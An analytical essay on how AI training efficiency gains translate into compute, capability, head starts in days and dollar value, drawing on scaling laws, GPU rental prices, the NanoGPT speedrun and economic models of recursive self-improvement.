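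Prices from completed deals support the reports. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) cites figures from the price index company Ornn showing that rents had fallen from their recent peaks by 8.8% for the B200, 16% for the H200 and 24% for the B300. The B200's rent peaked on November 8, so its decline was only a few weeks old, and the rent was still well above its late August level.

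Chip rents can fall even when demand does not. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, suggests that new limits on Chinese companies' access to chips abroad may leave more chips for American developers. Nvidia's next generation of chips also arrives in 2027, which gives owners a reason to rent out older ones before then.

Rents for small clusters are a poor guide to the cost of frontier training, since a large run needs tens of thousands of closely connected chips. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said that rents were falling for deployments of about 5,000 chips or fewer and rising for some tightly connected clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). SpaceX rents out GPUs, so Musk has an interest in defending its prices. Anthropic's decision on the H200s may reflect only a preference for newer chips. If rents for large clusters fall, the same training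 budget will buy more compute, which would offset part of any slowdown in revenue.

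## How much capability does a reinvested saving buy?

If a developer has the money and chips it needs and puts an entire efficiency gain into its next training run, its effective compute grows by the full efficiency multiplier, but the model does not improve by the same factor. Estimates of the improvement usually start from the model's error in predicting text.

### The scaling law for error

Raschka explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words, and its error depends on the probability it gave to "chocolate". A probability of 25% gives an error of −ln 0.25, or 1.39, while 50% gives 0.69. Averaging these errors over a long text gives the model's error, the same log-perplexity that OpenAI published for its models.

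As training compute grows, the error falls roughly as

L = L0 + k·C^(−g)

- L is the error, and C is training compute in FLOP. After an algorithmic improvement, C stands for effective compute.
- L0 is the irreducible error, which would remain even with unlimited compute. Text is partly unpredictable, and no model can be certain that the writer will choose "chocolate" over "coffee".
- k·C^(−g) is the reducible error. The constant k sets its size, and the exponent g sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows.

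The best-known values come from the 2022 paper in which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the Chinchilla model. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) restate the Chinchilla fit in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and it implies L0 = 1.69, k ≈ 1,070 and g ≈ 0.154. With these values, a run of 10^24 FLOP, about a third of DeepSeek-V3's, would have a reducible error of 0.22 and a total error of 1.91.

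If the developer fully reinvests a gain with multiplier m, the reducible error shrinks to m^(−g) times its old value. The percentage reduction is the same for small and large runs because k and the original compute cancel out.

| Gain, fully reinvested | Cut in reducible error, g = 0.154 | Cut in reducible error, g = 0.093 | Cut in total error at 10^24 FLOP, g = 0.154 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% saving | 0.15% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
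| Multiplier of 2 | 10% | 6% | 1.2% |
| Multiplier of 10 | 30% | 19% | 3.4% |

The lower exponent, 0.093, comes from later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, who report that Porian and colleagues found values between 0.092 and 0.106. Both groups used different text from Hoffmann's and divided it into tokens differently, so the lower values don't prove that 0.154 was wrong. The choice of exponent matters a great deal for large improvements, because halving the reducible error takes about 90 times as much effective compute at 0.154 and about 1,700 times as much at 0.093.

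Because returns diminish, a partial rebound yields much of the improvement of a full one. A developer that reinvests half of a twofold gain has 1.5 times its old effective compute. At g = 0.154, its reducible error falls by 6%, compared with 10% if it reinvests everything.

### Parameters or data?

A developer can spend extra compute on a larger model, on more text, or on both. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The full Chinchilla formula has a separate term for each:

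L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from too little text. To keep the total as low as possible at each compute budget, N must grow as C^0.45 and D as C^0.55. Doubling compute then allows 37% more parameters and 46% more tokens, and a tenfold increase allows 2.8 times the parameters and 3.5 times the tokens.

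When the compute gain is small, the split between parameters and training text hardly matters. If a developer starts from the best balance and uses a doubling of compute entirely for more parameters, the reducible error falls by 9.5%, compared with 10% under the best split. With a hundredfold increase, it falls by 36% instead of 51%, because most of the remaining reducible error then comes from the shortage of text.

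In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most extra compute into parameters. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that switching from this to the Chinchilla split gave a multiplier of 3.7 at 1.3×10^22 FLOP. Their figure assumes that developers had followed the earlier advice, but for many models it is unclear whether they had.

Today's developers deliberately depart from the Chinchilla split. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 400 tokens per active parameter, compared with the 20 per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. Patel and Han write that frontier models may exceed the recommended amount of training a hundredfold. Developers accept a slightly higher error than they could achieve with the same training compute because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run, both when serving users and during reinforcement learning.

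### Gains that depend on the size of the run

The table assumes that an improvement has the same multiplier at every scale. The best-studied counterexample is the comparison of transformers with the older LSTM design, mentioned at the start. The multipliers given there, 6.3 and 26, came from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' study; in the current version they are 7.9 and 29.

The team trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million on the same collection of web text. For each design and size, they separately tuned the learning rate, which controls how much each adjustment changes the parameters. They then fitted a curve for each design to its best result at each level of compute.

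The transformer's reducible error fell as C^(−0.093) and the LSTM's as C^(−0.067), where C is training compute. An LSTM therefore needs compute that grows as C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39, to match a transformer trained with C operations. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute.

Most other changes, by contrast, gave roughly the same small multiplier at every scale the team tested. The team also built a "retro" transformer without several improvements made since 2017, and its error fell almost as steeply as the modern version's (an exponent of 0.089).

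The experiments are tiny by current standards, so extending the curves to frontier runs is risky. The earlier version extended them to 10^23 FLOP and got a total efficiency gain of more than 20,000-fold. Epoch AI points out that no run in the study exceeded 10^18 FLOP and that the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17, less than a millionth of the target. The current version stops at 1.3×10^22 FLOP and gets a 3,360-fold gain. But if the gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the gain becomes 485-fold or 35,860-fold, respectively, even if the curves still match the measurements at 10^16 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues also found little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

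If their explanation is right, larger runs can raise measured efficiency without anyone discovering anything. The study describes a developer that trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year with a growing budget. Its efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. Some of the reported yearly efficiency gains may therefore result from growing budgets rather than cause them.

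The transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs gives the developer no extra benefit when it reinvests a saving. The developer already uses transformers, so doubling its compute only moves it along the transformer's own curve, which means about 6% less reducible error in this study. The growing advantage is only a measure of how much worse the developer would have done with LSTMs, which it abandoned years ago.

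A new method can change the slope of the curve again, in either direction. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Better data may be an example. Patel and Han suspect that the 12-fold gain they measured from better data would be smaller in a frontier run, because a small model has little capacity to spare for junk data, while a large one can absorb it and still learn from the rest.

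Improvements can also overlap. Multiplying the individual gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured gives a 21.7-fold gain, but all the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold gain. With the same degree of overlap, two methods that each double efficiency would together raise it about 2.5-fold, not fourfold. Patel and Han found much less overlap between better data and better models. A developer planning its next run should therefore measure a new method's gain with all its existing methods in place.

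### Distillation and the frontier

Distillation can produce very large multipliers that a developer cannot reinvest in the same way. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model trained on the outputs of a larger one called BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and used 3% of BERT's training compute, a multiplier of about 33.

Under the scaling law, a multiplier of 33 would cut the reducible error by about 40%. But the saving exists only because someone had already trained BERT. If the developer gives DistilBERT 33 times as much compute, it still has no better model than BERT to learn from. Epoch AI makes the same point about frontier models. If nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation lets developers reach existing capabilities with less compute, but it does not let a developer with 10^25 FLOP reach higher ones.

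The boundary is less strict in practice, because a developer can combine distillation with other kinds of training. Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled its reasoning model o3 from GPT-4.5. Reinforcement learning could then have made o3 more capable than GPT-4.5. Distillation also reduces the cost of serving users, which frees chips for a larger training run. In both cases, the additional training, rather than the distillation itself, produces the better frontier model.

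### When freed compute does not fit into one run

A developer can reinvest a gain from better algorithms by carrying out the run it had already planned. After a gain from faster chips or code, the same cluster performs more operations, and the developer needs a larger model and more text to use them well. The same is true when it moves chips from experiments or other work into the final run.

Data may run out first. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and a run with ten times as many operations would need about 52 trillion. A developer could filter the web heavily and repeat the best text dozens of times, but Patel and Han cite evidence that this works less well than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. Developers also generate synthetic text, but Patel and Han did not test how far it can replace new human writing. They warn that progress in pre-training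 would stall if the benefits of synthetic text turn out to be limited.

**Memory** limits the size of the model. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, but eight of its 80-gigabyte chips hold only 640. Training needs several times as much memory, because the chips also store information about how to adjust each parameter.

**Communication** limits how many chips can work together. The chips have to combine their results before each update to the model. With twice as many chips, each does half as much work between updates, but combining the results takes at least as long. If this lowers utilization from 30% to 25%, doubling the chips yields only 1.67 times as much computing. The capacity that Google recovered with its better scheduling rule would also be hard to gather into a single training run, because it is spread over data centers around the world.

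**Calendar time** rules out the simplest solution, which is to keep the same chips and train for longer. A longer run has to start earlier if the release date is fixed, so it begins with older methods and fewer chips. Suppose the effective compute available to a developer grows tenfold a year, or about 0.63% a day. Adding a day to a 50-day run increases its compute by 2%, which is worth the earlier start. Adding a day to a 200-day run increases it by only 0.5%, which is not. The two effects balance at

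365 ÷ ln 10 ≈ 159 days

Outside estimates that gw cites put the largest runs at three to four months, so developers have only a little room to extend them.

Patel and Han argue that research on model design has contributed most by loosening these limits. Mixture-of-experts models, more stable training methods and faster code such as FlashAttention let developers use amounts of compute that would once have caused a run to fail or take too long. A multiplier measured in a small experiment leaves out this benefit, so the 3.7-fold gain Patel and Han measured from better model recipes may understate what those recipes are worth to a developer with a lot of compute.

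### Lower error and greater usefulness

A customer can't tell from a 10% cut in reducible error what the new model can do, but OpenAI's own record gives a rough idea of the scale. GPT-3.5 had an error of about 0.99 on the company's test code and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At those errors, the models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

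A modest change in error can accompany a very large change in ability, but nobody could have predicted the change in ability from the change in error. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of error.

It is also hard to say how much effective compute such a drop requires, because OpenAI has not published the irreducible error of its test code. At an exponent of 0.15, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about five times as much effective compute if the irreducible error is 0.2, and about 80 times as much if it is 0.6.

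Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls pre-training error an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But Kaplan objects to using it as the basis for a limit on AI development, as OpenAI had proposed, partly because it ignores reinforcement learning. The Chinese columnist 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, reports the figures behind this objection, which extend the earlier comparison of GPT-4o and o3 to two more models. The scores come from Anthropic's internal capability index:

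| Model | Pre-training error | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest error but scored below both reasoning models. Similarly, the scores of three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet rose from 130 to 140 while their error hardly changed.

The first three rows have almost the same error because OpenAI, according to SemiAnalysis, built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model. Letting a model reason before it answers also does not lower this measure of error, according to overfeed.news.

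A developer that puts its freed compute into reinforcement learning would therefore appear to gain nothing in the scaling-law table, even if its model became far more useful. According to Epoch AI, Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that individual post-training improvements usually helped a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30. Under the scaling law, 30 times as much pre-training compute would cut the reducible error by about 40%.

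According to Lorica, Kaplan also warned that a limit on pre-training error would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. Kaplan was responding to a competitor's proposal and used an index that Anthropic designed, but the pattern does not depend on Anthropic's scoring, since few people who used both GPT-4o and o3 would have judged them equally capable.

Pre-training still matters. Raschka says that pre-training gives a model its knowledge and post-training lets the model use it. Raschka also finds it striking how closely the error still tracks how people perceive a model's performance. Pachocki goes further and describes most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. If so, a lower error raises what a developer can achieve with reinforcement learning, and the two uses of freed compute complement each other.

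### What a doubling buys on a capability index

For a broader measure, Epoch AI combined many tests into one score and found that the best models had improved by an average of about 0.6 units a year, as much as the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

This allows a rough conversion from effective compute to score. If the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, a tenfold gain adds 0.6 units and a doubling adds about 0.18. Under the earlier estimates of budgets and software progress, effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year if software efficiency triples annually, and 34-fold if it rises tenfold. The table shows each gain as a share of the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

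| Gain, fully reinvested | Effective compute grows 10-fold a year | Effective compute grows 34-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% saving | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Multiplier of 2 | 30% | 20% |
| Multiplier of 10 | 100% | 65% |

The higher our estimate of yearly software efficiency gains, the less capability we should attribute to a saving of a given size, because the same observed progress has to be divided among more doublings.

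The index reflects some progress that pre-training error does not. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pre-training error barely changed during most of that period. But the faster growth means that the average of 0.6 units a year may not hold for recent models, and that a twofold gain in pre-training may add more or less capability than a twofold gain in reinforcement learning.

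Benchmark scores are an imperfect measure of usefulness. Epoch AI notes that developers can tune a model to do well on tests without improving its real work as much, though it thinks models generalize well enough that this is only a modest correction. Equal gains on an index may also differ in value. A gain that takes a model from failing most of a company's tasks to completing them reliably could be worth far more than an equal gain on tasks it could already do.

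## What is a one-time saving worth when budgets keep growing?

Nobody knows what an extra point on a capability index is worth, so it is often easier to measure a saving by how much time it gains. Because effective compute grows every year, a developer that reinvests a saving reaches levels of capability it would have reached anyway, but sooner.

### The head start in days

Let G be the factor by which a developer's effective compute grows in a year, and m the efficiency multiplier of a new method. After t years the developer has G^t times its starting effective compute without the method and m × G^t with it. Without the method, it would have to wait until ordinary growth had supplied the missing factor of m. The wait is

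head start in years = ln m ÷ ln G

The table gives the result for three growth rates. At G = 12, software efficiency triples each year and training compute grows fourfold, close to the 4.1-fold growth that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models. At G = 50, software efficiency grows tenfold and compute fivefold. In the last column, compute stops growing but software efficiency still triples.

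| Gain, fully reinvested | G = 12 | G = 50 | G = 3 (compute stalls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% saving | 1.5 days | 0.9 days | 3.3 days |
| Multiplier of 1.2 | 27 days | 17 days | 61 days |
| Multiplier of 2 | 102 days | 65 days | 230 days |
| Multiplier of 10 | 338 days | 215 days | 765 days |

The same saving is worth fewer days when progress is faster because a developer without it can make up the difference sooner through ordinary growth. At G = 12, effective compute doubles every 102 days, so a method that doubles efficiency is worth 102 days. At G = 50, the same method is worth only 65 days, although it improves the model by just as much.

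If compute stops growing, the head start lengthens, perhaps by more than the last column shows. Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute could also slow algorithmic progress substantially, because the largest gains they measured appear only in large runs. If software efficiency then grew by only 1.6-fold a year, a doubling would give a head start of about a year and a half, and a 1% saving about eight days.

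Estimates of G are very uncertain, but the formula uses the logarithm of G, so its result varies much less than G does. Epoch AI's 80% interval for yearly software progress runs from 2-fold to 50-fold. If compute grows fourfold a year, a doubling of efficiency is worth 122 days at the low end of that interval and 48 days at the high end, which differ by a factor of about 2.5.

Differences in capability scores can be converted into time in the same way. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, identifies two pairs of Anthropic models on METR's graph that seem to share a pre-trained model. The scores within each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress on a trend of 29 points a year.

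If a developer instead uses a 1% saving to finish a 100-day run early, it gains one day. Reinvesting the saving is worth 1.5 days at G = 12 and 0.9 days at G = 50, so the two choices are nearly equal. Reinvesting is worth more if the run is shorter than 365 ÷ ln G days, which is 147 days at G = 12 and 93 days at G = 50.

### The value in money

Suppose a developer spends B dollars a year on training and a new method saves a share s of it. In the first year the saving is worth sB, whether the developer keeps the money or uses it to train a better model that would otherwise have cost that much more. Three rates determine what the saving is worth in later years:

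- n is the rate at which the budget grows, which makes the same percentage worth more dollars.
- q is the rate at which the saving decays. A faster kernel stops helping when the developer moves to a different chip or model design, and it stops being an advantage once engineers would have found the same trick without it.
- d is the discount rate, which reflects that money next year is worth less than money now.

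If all three are constant and compound continuously, the saving after t years is worth sB × e^((n − d − q)t) in today's money. Adding this up over all future years gives

present value = sB ÷ (d + q − n)

A 1% saving on a $1 billion yearly budget starts at $10 million a year. Suppose the discount rate is 10% and the saving decays at a continuous rate of 50%, which leaves about 61% of it after one year. If the budget stays flat, the saving is worth $10 million ÷ (0.1 + 0.5), or about $17 million. If the budget grows at a continuous rate of 40%, which is about 49% a year, the saving is worth $10 million ÷ (0.1 + 0.5 − 0.4), or $50 million, three times as much.

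The formula works only if d + q is larger than n, and frontier budgets have recently grown too fast for that. Growth of 2.4-fold a year is a continuous rate of 88%, while discounting and decay together come to 60%. At these rates, each year's saving is worth more than the last, and the total has no limit. No budget can grow that fast forever, so it makes more sense to count only a few years. Over the first three years, the 1% saving is worth about $47 million, compared with $14 million on a flat budget.

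B should include only the spending that the method makes cheaper. If the method helps only final training runs, B should cover only those runs, which made up about a tenth of OpenAI's development compute in 2024. The decay rate matters just as much and is harder to know. With a flat budget and no decay, the 1% saving would be worth $100 million instead of $17 million.

A larger budget raises the dollar value of a saving but does not lengthen the head start. At G = 12, a 1% saving puts a developer 1.5 days ahead whether it spends $100 million or $10 billion a year. After three years of 2.4-fold annual growth, a saving that has not decayed frees almost 14 times as many dollars a year as it did at first, but the developer is still 1.5 days ahead of where it would have been. For a saving of a given percentage, the head start depends only on the growth rate, and faster growth shortens it.

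This is why a finance department and a forecaster can reasonably disagree about the value of the same improvement. A few engineers who save $10 million a year have easily earned their salaries, but someone predicting when AI will reach a given capability can ignore the saving.

### A jump or a steeper line?

Effective compute that grows at a steady rate appears as a straight line on a logarithmic graph. A one-time saving raises the line without changing its slope, which economists call a level shift. A faster growth rate makes the line steeper, so the gap between it and the original line keeps widening.

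The table compares two one-time savings with a lasting rise in G from 12 to 13.2, which occurs if software efficiency grows 3.3-fold a year instead of 3-fold.

| Change | Lead after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time saving of 1% | 1.5 days | 1.5 days | 1.5 days |
| One-time doubling of efficiency | 102 days | 102 days | 102 days |
| G rises from 12 to 13.2 | 14 days | 70 days | 140 days |

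The small change in the growth rate overtakes the 1% saving in less than six weeks, but takes more than seven years to overtake the doubling. A one-time gain can therefore matter more than faster growth over the period most companies plan for.

A one-time jump and a faster growth rate are hard to tell apart soon after they happen. If a developer applies several saved-up improvements over a few months, the data points look like a steeper trend line. OpenAI's pre-training record may be an example. If gw is right that OpenAI applied two years of research at once, much of the sevenfold acceleration that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured is a jump, and the line should flatten once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

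How much time such a jump is worth depends on the trend used for comparison. If the faster pace held for nine months, log-perplexity fell by about 0.10 more than the old trend predicted. OpenAI would have needed more than four years to achieve that extra reduction at the old pace, but would need less than eight months at the new one. The four-year figure probably overstates the jump's value, because the old pace was slow partly for reasons that OpenAI seems to have fixed.

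A jump and a steeper slope can also occur together. dprkay expected Anthropic's Mythos models to show a large jump, then a moderate acceleration as the company began using them internally. METR's assessment counts against a jump alone, but dprkay finds that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep fits the graph well. Many combinations would fit, because there are only a few models after the break.

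On LessWrong, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the slope of OpenAI's capability trend roughly doubled in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Someone who tracked only the leading company might think AI had accelerated twice, although each company had accelerated only once. nostalgebraist suspects that both were benefiting from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later.

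Todd says in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an upward curve in benchmark results would be the clearest sign of a real acceleration. Whether the results curve upward depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a faster trend after reasoning models appeared, but not on an index built from the coding test WeirdML V2, where a single straight line fitted best. That test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

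### How small savings add up to a trend

One-time savings that arrive regularly compound into a growth rate. The number needed for a year's progress is the logarithm of the year's total efficiency gain divided by the logarithm of the gain from each saving. Tripling efficiency in a year takes about six 1.2× gains (ln 3 ÷ ln 1.2) or about 110 savings of 1%, one every three and a third days. A tenfold increase takes about 13 gains of 1.2× or 230 savings of 1%.

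These counts hold only if each saving keeps its full effect when combined with the others. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the combined gain, measured in doublings, was only about two-thirds of the expected gain. With that much overlap, tripling efficiency would take nine multipliers of 1.2 or about 160 savings of 1%, each measured separately.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides a rare complete record of how savings accumulate. Contestants train a small language model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, until its prediction error on web text falls to a fixed level. They all use eight Nvidia H100 chips, and the fastest time wins. Each record holder publishes the code and the next contestant builds on it, so the times already account for overlap between savings.

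METR (2026) reviewed all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup, and each record cut it by about 4% on average. METR also rated how original each idea was, with help from Claude Code. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as adopting a newly released software library, made training about 21 times faster, and deeper ideas sped it up a further 1.5 times or so.

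The savings varied widely in size. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the tenth record at 7.8 minutes, so the first nine improvements delivered half of the eventual speedup, measured in doublings. Progress was also uneven over time. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell by a fifth in three months.

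Recent savings are about the size of Google's. In *modded nanoGPT WR* (May 2026), djdumpling described how three Yale students set a record of 81.2 seconds by saving 0.6 seconds, or 0.7%, after dozens of failed experiments. *Aster* (2026) lists records set by three AI systems, with savings of 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6%.

Finding a small saving can take a lot of computing. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI coding agents that worked for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps. They made about 10,000 runs and used 14,000 H200 chip-hours. The best result cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, or 2%. At $5 per chip-hour, the search would have cost about $70,000, not counting the agents themselves, though Prime Intellect used chips that were otherwise idle. Under the flat-budget assumptions above, a 2% saving repays that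 cost for any developer spending more than about $2 million a year on training, as long as the saving carries over to its own models.

The main doubt about the contest as a guide to frontier training is whether such savings carry over. Some clearly have. Contestants invented Muon, an optimizer (the part of the program that decides how to adjust the parameters), and the developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison (2026) quotes, used many of the contest's improvements in a separate project that trained a model better than the original GPT-2 for about $73, compared with the roughly $43,000 OpenAI spent on the original in 2019. But the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to work in larger models.

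The contest's speed also exaggerates the underlying trend. A 31-fold gain in 22 months is more than sixfold a year, but many early records applied techniques that other developers were already using. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach instead spreads the gains over the years since GPT-2's release in 2019 and gets about 1.6-fold a year, equivalent to 47 savings of 1%. This estimate excludes gains from better data, because the contest's rules hold the training data constant. Including them raises Gundlach's rough estimate to 2.2-fold a year.

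At the frontier, a few large changes may matter more than a long series of small ones. In Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the efficiency gains up to 2023, measured in doublings. Most of the other changes they examined gave less than 1.5-fold each. On that evidence, large gains are rare, with long periods of small refinements between them. But the extrapolation starts from tiny models, so it is as uncertain a guide to today's companies as the contest is.

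### Is a 1% saving negligible or the start of an acceleration?

People have treated Google's 1% cut in Gemini's training time as both negligible and important, sometimes in the same article. *How Google Created an AI That Improves Itself* (Romero, 2025) treats AlphaEvolve's efficiency figures as too small to matter for a high-level analysis, yet describes the system as "the dawn of recursive AI" because it improves the models it runs on.

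It is fair to call a single saving "negligible" in terms of time, because a head start of a day or so is shorter than many of the delays that affect a large training run. But the same saving is worth millions of dollars a year to a large developer. Small savings also add up, and a developer that passed up twenty of them would fall about a month behind at G = 12.

The 1% saving is weak evidence that software progress is accelerating. Existing estimates of software progress already include the small savings that engineers find every year. If Google's engineers would soon have found a similar improvement themselves, AlphaEvolve only helped the company stay on its usual trend. To raise yearly software progress from 3-fold to 3.3-fold, AlphaEvolve would have to find about ten savings of this size every year that people would not have found without it.

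Google DeepMind now uses AlphaEvolve regularly and may well have found other such savings, but a list of them would not show how many would not have been found without it. Google DeepMind also reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve cut kernel optimization from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. That is better evidence of acceleration, because it could make later savings arrive faster.

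## When does a one-time saving speed up later progress?

A one-time saving speeds up later progress if it adds enough to the developer's research capacity. For example, a better model can write code for experiments or earn money to hire more researchers. But each improvement uses up an idea, and the next one is usually harder to find, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

### A model of research with harder ideas

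Economists usually study this question with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation across the whole economy. Applied to AI, it becomes

growth rate of A = c × R^a × A^(−b)

- A is the efficiency multiplier, and c is a constant.
- R is research input, which can include people, AI systems and compute for experiments.
- a is the productivity of research input. It is usually below 1 because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.
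- b is how quickly ideas get harder to find as efficiency improves.

The ratio a/b is the returns to research, r. If research effort grows steadily, efficiency doubles r times each time cumulative effort doubles.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, uses median values equivalent to a = 0.3 and b = 0.25, which give r = 1.2. With these values, doubling research labor speeds up progress by 23%, and doubling efficiency slows it by 16% if research input stays the same.

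### What happens to a 1% lead

Suppose two developers are identical until one of them finds a 1% saving. If the saving doesn't increase that developer's research input, its efficiency then grows about 0.25% more slowly than its rival's because its next ideas are slightly harder to find, and its lead shrinks.

Now suppose that each 1% gain in efficiency raises research input by f%, so f measures how much of the saving reaches research. R is then proportional to A^f, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(fa − b). For a small lead, once efficiency has grown K-fold,

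lead = starting lead × K^(fa − b)

The lead shrinks if f × r is below 1, stays the same if it equals 1, and grows if it is above 1. The table shows what happens to a 1% lead under Forethought's median values.

| f | f × r | Lead after efficiency grows 10-fold | Lead after it grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.79% | 0.50% |
| 0.83 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.12% | 1.41% |

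If efficiency triples each year, a tenfold gain takes about two years. Even in the bottom row, the lead grows slowly because r is close to 1. The third row matches the constant head start calculated in the last section. If f is 0, a head start of 1.5 days falls to about 0.8 days by the time efficiency grows tenfold.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the threshold with an AI system that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles, and the same chips can run two such systems. If the next doubling takes four papers, it also takes two months. If it takes six papers, it takes three months and progress slows. If it takes only three papers, it takes a month and a half, and if each later doubling is also three-quarters as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. They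 call such runaway progress on fixed hardware a software intelligence explosion, and they expect physical limits to end it eventually.

Even then, a small saving would give the developer only a short head start. If research input depends only on A, a 1% saving moves the developer to a later point on the path it was already following. If efficiency was tripling each year when the developer found the saving, it reaches every later milestone 3.3 days early. Its lead in efficiency widens only because progress accelerates, so the same 3.3 days bring a larger gain.

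### How much of a saving reaches research?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for estimating f. It measures capability on Epoch AI's index, scaled so that Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. A 1% gain in effective compute adds about 0.065 points. The paper puts r at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. Under those assumptions, self-sustaining acceleration requires each extra point to raise research effort by at least 15%.

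The actual figure has been about 9%, by their rough calculation. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers. A 1% saving therefore raises research effort by about 0.56%, so f is about 0.56.

This is probably too high as an average, since Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. But f seems to be rising, so the average may understate the value of the latest improvements. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

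A saving can also be lost before it benefits research. In the model from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), only a fraction of the potential gain survives development, and it returns to research after a delay. A developer that saves compute on training has to train and test a better model before that model can help its researchers. If it uses the freed chips to serve customers instead, research benefits only through the extra revenue.

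That revenue creates another loop, in which a better model earns more money, which pays for the compute to train a still better one. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of the loops add up, so two loops that are each too weak to produce acceleration can do so together. Suppose the research loop has a strength of 0.56 and revenue rises with the square root of effective compute, as in an earlier example. If investment rises in proportion to revenue, the revenue loop adds 0.5, for a total of 1.06. Progress would then accelerate, but this would depend on growing compute and would probably be slow, because developers have to raise money, buy chips and build data centers.

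### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07. The table also includes two estimates by Ho and Whitfill that Tadepalli reports.

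| Estimate | Main evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Several kinds of software | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Forethought, 2025 | Image recognition, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 | Frontier developers | about 1 | none given |
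| Tadepalli, 2026 | Cost of running and training models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

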